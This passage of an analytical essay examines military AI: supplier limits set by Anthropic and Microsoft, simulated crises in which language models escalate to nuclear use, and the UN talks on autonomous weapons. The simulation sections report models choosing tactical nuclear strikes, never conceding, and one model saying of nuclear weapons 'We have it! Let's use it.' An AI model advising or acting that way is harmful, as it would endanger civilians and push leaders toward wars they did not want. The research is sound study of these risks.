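Anthropic's limit on weapons also did not cover most of what this kind of software does in war. Claude's work in Maven was decision support, with a person approving each strike, and neither of Anthropic's two restrictions prevented Central Command from using it to rank targets in Iran. The limit applied to about the same weapons as the Pentagon's directive, those that attack without a human decision. Both permitted strikes in which the analyst reviewing the target had only three minutes and a misleading summary.

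### What Microsoft cut off

Microsoft's dispute with Israel's Unit 8200 tested a power that Anthropic lacked. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that the unit, which built much of Israel's targeting software, was storing a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the archive had been used to help prepare air strikes in Gaza.

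Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. A review published in May found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. The company does not read what customers store, so in a later review it searched its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that these records supported parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions used by one unit but kept its other contracts with the ministry, including those for cybersecurity.

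The withdrawal seems to have had little effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the August article, well before the cut-off, and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official said the military had lost no operational capability. Officials have an obvious reason to say so, but no evidence has emerged that the withdrawal changed how Israel chose its targets. A ceasefire began in Gaza about two weeks after the cut-off, which left little time for any effect to appear.

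Microsoft could act because it hosted the service and could close an account itself, whereas Anthropic could not alter or shut off a model running on a classified American network. Even so, Microsoft learned of the problem from journalists and took seven weeks to act on their report. A supplier that respects its customers' privacy is unlikely to notice misuse on its own, and a military that wants to hide something will choose a supplier or type of contract that rules out monitoring.

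Microsoft enforced existing terms that a foreign customer, the Israeli military, had apparently broken. Anthropic declined to sign new terms with its own government, and nobody has shown that the Pentagon broke the old ones. The Israeli case is the more serious loss of state control, because a foreign company switched off part of a military's intelligence system. The United States nevertheless reacted more harshly than Israel, which moved its data, by trying to cut Anthropic off from much of its market.

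### Whether supplier limits help the public control force

Whenever a supplier drops a limit, the defence ministry gains freedom, but voters gain control only if a law or institution then governs how the ministry uses that freedom. "Any lawful use" is a fair principle where the law is clear, but American law on autonomous weapons consists largely of a directive that the Pentagon wrote, can revise and can partly waive in urgent cases. Removing the supplier's limit therefore gave more control to the Pentagon than to the public.

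A limit that a company states openly before signing a contract does little to weaken public control, because officials can reject it, legislators can debate it and competitors can offer alternatives. Anthropic stated its limits this way and could not disable its model to enforce them. A hidden refusal, or the power to disable a model during an operation, would be a real threat to public control. The White House was right to demand in its June 2026 memorandum that no company hold such power over software that American forces depend on.

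Even limits that suppliers state publicly add only modest protection. Anthropic's limits did not cover target lists, a rival announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban, and Microsoft's customer moved elsewhere. The limits were useful mainly because the public learned from them that a leading maker of these models did not trust its own product to kill without supervision, and that American law might allow such use anyway. Punishing Anthropic gives the next supplier with doubts about its model a reason to keep quiet about them.

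Congress could settle most of these disputes by deciding which choices a machine may make, rather than leaving that to Hegseth or Amodei. Contracts could cover much of the rest. They could let the military keep a tested copy of the model that the supplier cannot access, and require the supplier to give six months' notice before withdrawing and to disclose every serious failure it finds. The military would then have time to replace a supplier that refused a particular use, and would know why the supplier had refused.

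## Language models in simulated international crises

A state could win every dispute with its suppliers, have an officer approve every order, and still end up in a war its leaders did not want, because controlling its own system does not give it control over how that system and a rival's react to each other. Suppose the state's software detects that a rival has moved missile launchers out of their garrison, and recommends dispersing the state's own launchers. The rival's software detects the dispersal and recommends putting the rival's launchers on alert. The first state's software then correctly reports that the rival is on alert. Both systems work as designed, but after a few rounds each side has good evidence that the other is preparing to attack.

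Something similar happened in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A large automated sell order hit an already unsettled market, trading programs reacted to each other's sales, and the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, before regaining much of the loss the same afternoon. No firm had planned this. The comparison with war is weak in two ways. Trading programs act within milliseconds without human approval, while governments usually have hours or days, enough time to telephone the other side. But a missile strike cannot be undone, whereas American exchanges cancelled the worst trades that day.

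Trading firms also see their programs interact every day, whereas rival military systems may interact for the first time in a crisis. Researchers have therefore studied such interactions in simulations, mostly with language models, which armies have begun using to generate courses of action.

### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented nations interacting over 14 days. In each run, copies of a single model controlled all eight nations. The team tested five models, with ten runs per model for each of three starting situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes.

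The researchers scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. No model significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. GPT-3.5 escalated most. Its average score in the neutral situation rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in roughly 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent of its actions, and its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it."

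A lower average score does not always mean a safer model. In the neutral situation, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 and Llama-2-Chat 4.44, although GPT-4 committed no violent acts and Llama-2-Chat sometimes launched nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions, and the score adds them up.

Rivera's study had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national security experts (214 people) with three OpenAI models that simulated such teams in separate games. The players advised the US president in a crisis near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. They first set the rules for using a new AI weapon, then learned that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

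GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Even when teams of experts began with de-escalation, the estimated chance of an aggressive second move was 65 per cent.

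The models were poor substitutes for particular people. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described all the simulated players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. GPT-3.5 also fired at Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known recent experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026). He had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. One state had more nuclear weapons and better technology, while the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

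On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Each option had a hidden value between −95 and 1,000, and the side whose option had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap. A large enough lead ended the game.

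At the nuclear levels, an action also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised it by one to three steps. The opponent saw the resulting action but did not learn that it was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
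| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached full nuclear war | 0% | 7%, by choice | 14%, by accident |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets with smaller weapons. Threats rarely worked, with opponents de-escalating after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options, even when it was losing. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

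GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level in one game out of six, and with one it did so in all eight. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, so Gemini predicted a conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets, and an accident turned them into full nuclear war. (Three of the paper's footnotes state that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war itself, but the main text explains both cases in detail as accidents and is probably right.)

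This was the closest any of these games came to a war that neither side wanted. Gemini had learned a pattern that no longer held, and GPT-5.2 caused more destruction than it had chosen. A model that seems restrained in tests without a deadline may therefore lose that restraint when a crisis imposes one.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne's rules gave the models good reason to escalate, because a player gained territory by choosing a higher escalation level than its opponent. Until someone had used a nuclear weapon, a single tactical strike counted for more in the territory calculation (450 points) than a threat to destroy cities (350 points). The models did not see these numbers, but they did see how territory had shifted after earlier turns.

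The main penalty for nuclear war in the game was the loss of military forces. The published rules contain no penalty for dead civilians, fallout or a public that turns against its government. Real leaders would face all of these and might die themselves.

The instructions also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, they stated that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". A model deliberately chose full nuclear war only once, in this scenario. Other scenarios described backing down as a disaster, which may help explain why no model made a concession.

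The headline figure of 95 per cent may overstate how many games involved nuclear use. Payne counted any action worth 450 or more as tactical nuclear use, but two of the options above that level only threaten strikes on cities. He reports that such threats came before any nuclear use three times. If those were three games in which nobody ever fired a nuclear weapon, the share of games with actual use would fall to 81 per cent, which is still very high.

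A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, argues that luck may explain why GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war and Claude did not. This is a fair point, because Claude often chose a level just two steps below full nuclear war, and an accident could have escalated it those last two steps.

In response to the criticism that his scenarios primed the models, Payne points out that the models behaved very differently under the same instructions, and that each played both states. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, so the rules did not force escalation. But all three models played for the same rewards, so the differences between them do not show how much any of them would escalate under other rules. Payne also concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines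 from the effects of other parts of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines had different storylines from those without.

### The same model under different rules

Two experiments from August 2026 also included GPT-5.2. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 written scenarios. Of these, 76 concerned a crisis or conflict and offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. No opponent responded to the models' recommendations, and there was no prize for winning. The team varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, shuffling the options.

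Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a much harsher test. The model advised a nuclear power in the last round of a contest for resources against a state that could not retaliate. In the instructions, Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win and that a nuclear launch would win at once, without mentioning civilians or ethics.

| Experiment | Main incentive | What GPT-5.2 did |
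|---|---|---|
| Payne | Escalating further than the opponent gains territory | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 64% of games, never chose full nuclear war |
| Jensen and colleagues | None | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Launching guarantees victory | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

GPT-5.2 almost never recommended using nuclear weapons in one experiment and almost always did in another. These rates are not fixed properties of the model, so they cannot predict what it would advise in a real crisis. The results suggest that models respond strongly to how their instructions define success, so a military that tells its software only to win may get advice that ignores everything else.

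Small changes in wording can matter too. In Touchent's test, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, and the rest of the prompt still in English, the figure was 37 per cent. The test ran each version only 30 times, but the larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

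*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) found a similar sensitivity in 3,604 simulated games about American pressure on Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back to near its usual level.

### Messages and known endings

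*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolated the interaction between rivals more cleanly. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player did best by attacking alone but both did better under mutual peace than mutual attack. Four models played 20 games under each of four sets of conditions.

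| Conditions | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds, no messages | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, no messages | 81.3% |
| Two players, exactly ten rounds, no messages | 100% |

Messages reduced war by about a third, even though players could break any promise they made in them. Knowing when the game would end made war certain. In theory, a player has no reason to keep the peace in the last round, so its opponent has a reason to attack in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The result supports Payne's finding about deadlines with a fairer comparison, because only the players' knowledge of the ending changed.

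Most wars without a known ending began in the first round, before a gradual spiral like the one between the two missile forces could develop. The models inferred danger from the rules before their opponent had done anything.

### From a game to a war

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar, and Andrew Reddie, a specialist in wargames, think it is a mistake to draw conclusions about real crises from such games. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that militaries run wargames to study human judgment, and that games between models provide data only about models. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat, and because governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

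That explanation is plausible but untested, and it cannot be complete. The models in Jensen's study presumably learned from much the same literature, yet they rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. They chose nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of crisis answers, depending on the model.

The strongest reason for caution about these simulations is that no state is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. Payne agrees that nobody proposes handing over that decision, but he expects AI to influence the choice of targets, the assessment of escalation and communication in a crisis. Militaries need data about how models behave for these uses.

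The critics are therefore right that the 95 per cent figure does not measure how likely a nuclear war is. Jensen's low figure is not reassuring either, because it came from single questions with no opponent. The experiments are more useful for identifying what makes a model's advice more dangerous, such as deadlines, a narrow definition of success and a lack of communication between rivals.

### How advice could change a decision

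A leader in a crisis usually chooses among a few options that staff have prepared. Software that drafts these options can influence the leader's decision, especially if the leader trusts it too much. A list with two kinds of attack and one vague diplomatic proposal makes attack look like the normal response. The leader may never consider an option missing from the list, such as sending a private message to the other side.

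The advice can also depend on chance. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and something milder in others. An officer who asks only once will not see this variation, while one who wants support for a tough response can keep asking until he gets it, then present that answer as the software's recommendation.

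Models may also affect what leaders expect of an enemy. In the same study, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of that difference may reflect real doctrine. But if American analysts used such a model to predict North Korea's next move, they could come to expect a nuclear threat and recommend preparations that would give North Korea a reason to make one.

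Deadlines may be the most dangerous thing for software to get wrong. In summarizing an intelligence report, a model might shorten "could launch within 12 hours" to "launch expected within 12 hours". This would turn a possibility into a deadline, and leaders who might have waited for better information would think they must act first. If the rival's software made the same kind of mistake, both governments would be rushing to meet deadlines that neither had set. Staff could guard against this by checking every deadline against its original source before it reaches a leader, and by asking the rival directly what its movements mean.

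None of these experiments tested people and models together. Lamparth and colleagues had experts and models play the same crisis, but separately. A better test would give half of the expert teams a model's advice, let the teams play against each other, and vary whether the advice included a deadline. It could show whether people correct advice that favours escalation or act on it against the other team.

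## Negotiations on limits: the UN weapons talks, REAIM and bilateral pledges

Rival states could lower the risk of rushing into war by agreeing in advance on what their software may do and how to check alarming reports. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to draft a text by the end of 2028, but they did not agree on whether it will be a treaty.

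The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and each protocol binds the states that join it. Other forums cover more uses of AI but produce only non-binding pledges.

| Forum | What it covers | Is it binding? | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
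| CCW expert group | Lethal autonomous weapons | A protocol would bind the states that join it, but none exists | Two more years of drafting, 2027–2028 |
| UN General Assembly | Autonomous weapons and, in separate resolutions, other military AI | No | 163 states voted for negotiations in October 2026 |
| REAIM summits | Military AI in general | No | 35 of 85 states signed the February 2026 declaration |
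| US-led Political Declaration | Military AI in general, including decision support | No | Dozens of states have endorsed it since 2023 |
| US-China statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | The two presidents agreed on it in November 2024 |

### Promises outside the treaty talks

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in 2023, and China endorsed its declaration. In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 states endorsed a second declaration, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating states signed, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not, according to Volpi Hiebert. The 2026 declaration drew on a report by an expert commission that wanted states to rule out letting AI authorise a nuclear strike. Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*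 contrasts the Biden administration, which led the early diplomacy on military AI, with the Trump administration, which has undermined it. Because the declarations have no legal force, signing one evidently does little to constrain the next president.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it promise to test their systems, to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and to train users well enough to reduce automation bias. These promises fit Maven better than the Geneva text does, because they also cover software that only recommends targets. But nobody checks whether states keep them. By May 2026 the Pentagon had trained only a small fraction of the people who used its commercial language models. Many of those users probably do office work, but the United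 States was still slow to act on its own declaration. Human Rights Watch also objects that the vague language of "responsibility" in such documents can obscure duties that states already have under international law.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the pledge in their accounts of the meeting, but neither account provides a way to verify it. The pledge is still believable because neither government has a reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. But it doesn't cover software that advises the leader making that decision.

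### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The CCW expert group had a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report defines lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that humanitarian law applies to them, calls for control and human judgment, and lists ways to reduce risks and assign responsibility. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental" at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

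The definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it to do. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch explained that a weapon falls outside the definition if it attacks a particular formation that soldiers have identified, but inside it if soldiers specify only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon picks the individual targets. This is clearer than the Pentagon's directive on weapons that attack groups of targets, but it doesn't settle the case of a drone swarm sent after a tank formation that has since scattered, because the drones cannot identify which tanks belonged to the original formation.

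Negotiators removed some of the most important safeguards in the final hours. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the closed talks and documents it had obtained, reported that American and Russian diplomats made numerous changes over about 15 hours. According to LB.ua, the deleted provisions were a requirement that autonomous systems work "predictably" and "reliably", a reference to ethical considerations, and a rule that a person must review targets identified by AI before a strike. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as others, and smaller delegations could not keep up. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) and reports in other outlets repeated the story, but all relied on the Post. Austria gave the account some independent support when it told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had brought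 fundamental changes at the last minute, though it did not name them.

The text kept a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. This is weaker than requiring reliability. A commander who understands that a drone misidentifies one vehicle in ten could meet the requirement, but a reliability rule could still forbid the drone's use. One delegation offered a more innocent explanation for the dispute over these words. According to another United Nations transcript, it said that such terms have separate technical meanings and that a system needs to be predictable enough to inform human judgment. It also wanted to restore the word "realistic" to a paragraph on simulations.

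Even the rules that remained in the text create no new obligations. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the word "must" in the text only restates duties states already have. Turkey also stated that the references to control do not require constant direct human control over a weapon.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Support for a treaty had grown quickly before the November conference. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) had reported 42 a year earlier. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for negotiations on "an instrument", and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair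 proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

The 163 states may not all want binding rules, because an instrument can also be a set of voluntary guidelines. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots puts the number that favour a binding instrument at 130. The public seems to agree. In a survey co-published by the Future of Life Institute, which supports a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents favoured one.

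But the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal, and it last adopted a protocol in 2003. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 negotiating days a year and a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft in 2027.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the draft text changed during the conference. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though few delegates seemed to know what that meant. Around two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and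 to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write the text, and states will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

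Løvold's conclusion that the United States and Russia got what they wanted is mostly right, since each can still veto a protocol. But according to a Reuters report summarised in Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026), the United States had sought a five-year mandate for a non-binding agreement. It accepted a two-year mandate that left open the possibility of a protocol.

The talks only partly support the idea that competition prevents restraint. Although the United States and Russia are rivals, they sought similar changes to the text. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would gain from a limit that each could enforce on the other. They may doubt that anyone could enforce such a limit, or they may value their own freedom to use these weapons more than a limit on the other's use.

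### Most targeting software falls outside the talks

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The Russian drones found without antennas near Zaporizhzhia would meet this definition. Maven, the Gospel and Lavender would not, because a person approves each strike. A treaty based on the definition would probably not have changed how Israel approved targets in Gaza, or how the United States approved the school in Minab as a target.

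The deleted rule on human review came closest to covering such cases, though it was part of a text on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly has begun to address the rest of military AI separately. Under its resolution 80/58, states and other groups held informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, but the exchanges could not produce binding rules either.

Human Rights Watch used those exchanges to call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It would last until states ensure, among other conditions, that the systems are predictable and traceable, do not rely on unreliable data, and work at a speed and scale people can follow. Militaries would have to show that their systems meet these conditions, and they have published almost no error rates for the software they already use. Human Rights Watch also warns that armies are testing systems in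 combat, and that data from one war may be a poor test of software used in another.

The proposal's main weakness is the word "basis". Read broadly, it could cover any satellite image in which software has drawn a box around a truck. It could also cover tools that prevent mistakes, such as Central Command's new check for civilian buildings. A narrower rule would let software flag a target as doubtful or remove it from a list, but not add one. Such a rule would have blocked Lavender's lists while allowing a program to warn that a supposed naval building was a school. But it would also stop an army from using software to find a missile launcher that was about to fire, and no state under attack is likely to accept that.

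A moratorium is also unlikely to win support from the states that matter most, because those already using this software in war would have to give up an advantage. It could still influence governments that have not yet bought such software, which could require published error rates before signing a contract.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images and watch workers cut up a bomber, but they can observe much less when the limits apply to software. A state could delete a forbidden program from every drone while inspectors watch and keep a copy on a memory card.

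Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of an approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They could use it to prove that the program on a particular drone today is the one they examined, but not that the crew will keep using it next week. Nor would the fingerprint help them predict how a program that nobody fully understands will behave in snow.

A lawful weapon can also contain forbidden software. Terminal guidance and full autonomy can use the same camera and computer, and the difference may be a setting. The Ukrainian quadcopters that reportedly switched to "Terminator" mode near Bakhmut would have looked like ordinary drones beforehand. The September definition helps somewhat, because it counts a drone that can choose its own targets as autonomous even while a pilot is flying it. Inspectors would not have to find out how each crew used its drones, but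 strict limits would affect far more drones, and more states would object.

States are also reluctant to show anyone their code. Turkey put on record that nothing in the expert group's report requires states to share source code or training data. Commercial secrecy is one reason, and military secrecy is another. An inspector who learned that a model fails to recognise tanks under a certain camouflage net could tell an enemy, who could then use that net to hide its tanks.

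The United States has instead proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to these weapons, and India supports a similar approach. These could help lawyers and engineers understand each other's procedures, but they would not reveal a violation that a state wanted to hide. Wreckage may be better evidence, because a state would struggle to claim that an operator was controlling a captured drone with no antenna. However, investigators usually find such evidence only after the weapon has been used.

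### Logs, target limits, hotlines, tests and tempo

Audit logs would help with decision-support software, where inspecting the weapon reveals almost nothing. A useful log would record the age and source of the intelligence, the software version, its recommendation, any warnings shown, and what each reviewer opened and for how long. With such a log, the Pentagon could say whether AI had contributed to a particular strike. A state could publish a fingerprint of each day's log without revealing its contents, so that a court or parliament could check whether anyone had changed it. The fingerprint would not show whether officers had left something out, and the state could still refuse to open the log. The Pentagon's handling of the Minab inquiry suggests that this limitation is serious. Audits therefore depend on a domestic institution with the power to demand the records.

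Limits on target types are easier for outsiders to check, because investigators can sometimes read a program's list of target types from a captured computer, as Ukrainian experts say they did after the Zaporizhzhia attack. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. But the target in Zaporizhzhia was apparently a propane tank, so a ban on targeting people would not have prevented the three deaths there. A stricter rule could restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and keep them out of towns. That would rule out petrol stations as targets, but software could still mistake a tractor for a tank.

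Hotlines need no inspection, and rivals could set them up without a treaty. An officer could call to explain that a drone had strayed because of a fault, or to ask why launchers were moving. In Chupilkin's simulated games, players who could exchange messages went to war less often. But real hotlines fail when one side won't talk, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Hotlines also do nothing for people killed in mistaken strikes that don't risk widening a war.

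Test standards appeal even to states that oppose new law, because those states also want weapons that work. But testing is hard to keep up when software changes often. To be 95 per cent confident that a program's error rate is below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 trials without an error. If developers replace the program every ten weeks, that is more than four trials a day. Testing it separately in five kinds of weather and terrain would take about 21 a day. Simulations could supply many of these trials, so it matters whether they have to be realistic. France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems among the issues the expert group had left unresolved. Without a rule on when a change requires a new test, a state could test only the first version of a program and use a later one untested.

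Tempo limits would most directly address the problem seen in Gaza and Iran, but they would be the hardest to enforce between states, because outsiders cannot see how long each review takes. A limit on the number of strikes would be easier to check, but it would affect a careful army with many reviewers as much as a careless one with few. Each state could instead set its own limit based on staffing and record it in the audit log, but an army at war would be tempted to raise the limit when targets accumulated.

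### The case that existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It added that these weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should decide how to exercise control. The United States favours voluntary norms and more work on how existing rules apply. India worries that stigma could hinder legitimate research and wants any instrument to respect states' different security situations. China takes a vaguer position, calling only for a mandate that everyone can accept.

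Part of this case against a new treaty is sound. Attackers must already distinguish civilians from combatants and verify targets, whatever tools they use, and a new treaty would not have changed whether the Minab strike was lawful. A badly drafted rule could also block a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

But Austria warns that without clearer rules, each state will interpret the law in its own way. If Russia alone decides what control means, it can send a drone with no antenna into a city and claim that people controlled it by choosing the destination. The deletions in September also weaken the American and Russian position. Human Rights Watch argues that the law already requires attackers to foresee a weapon's effects with sufficient confidence. If so, a rule that weapons must be predictable would have added little to the two governments' obligations. They may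 have feared that courts would interpret "predictable" more strictly than the law now requires, but that would mean existing law is less clear than they claim.

Another objection is that early rules favour violators, because a state that cheats keeps a weapon that compliant states give up, and software makes cheating easy to hide. Recent withdrawals from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines support this worry. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. AI targeting has produced no example as clear of a rival's conduct undoing a limit.

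However, states have sometimes agreed on early rules that lasted. In 1995, CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people, before such weapons were in wide use, and the United States, Russia, China and Israel all joined the ban. Agreement was easier in that case because armies had little need to blind soldiers permanently and could keep lasers for aiming. Limits on AI weapons will probably last longest where armies also lose little by accepting them, as with a ban on machines that hunt individual people in cities. Armies would lose far more from a ban on drones that can finish an attack after being jammed, and Ukraine and Russia would have strong reasons to break it.

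A binding protocol would also be harder to abandon in wartime than a national policy. Under the CCW, a state that tries to leave while it is fighting remains bound until the conflict ends, whereas the Pentagon can waive its own senior review in urgent cases. The mine ban treaty has a similar clause, so Ukraine had to break with the treaty openly, by announcing a suspension that the text does not provide for.

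States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW, where any single state can block an agreement. Supporters of a mine ban did this after the CCW produced only weaker restrictions in 1996. The United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined the resulting treaty, and they would probably stay out of a new one on autonomous weapons. A new treaty could still bind many of the countries that buy or host such weapons, and their companies. But South Africa and South Korea warned against moving to another forum, because rules written without the main military powers might not affect the armies most likely to use these weapons.
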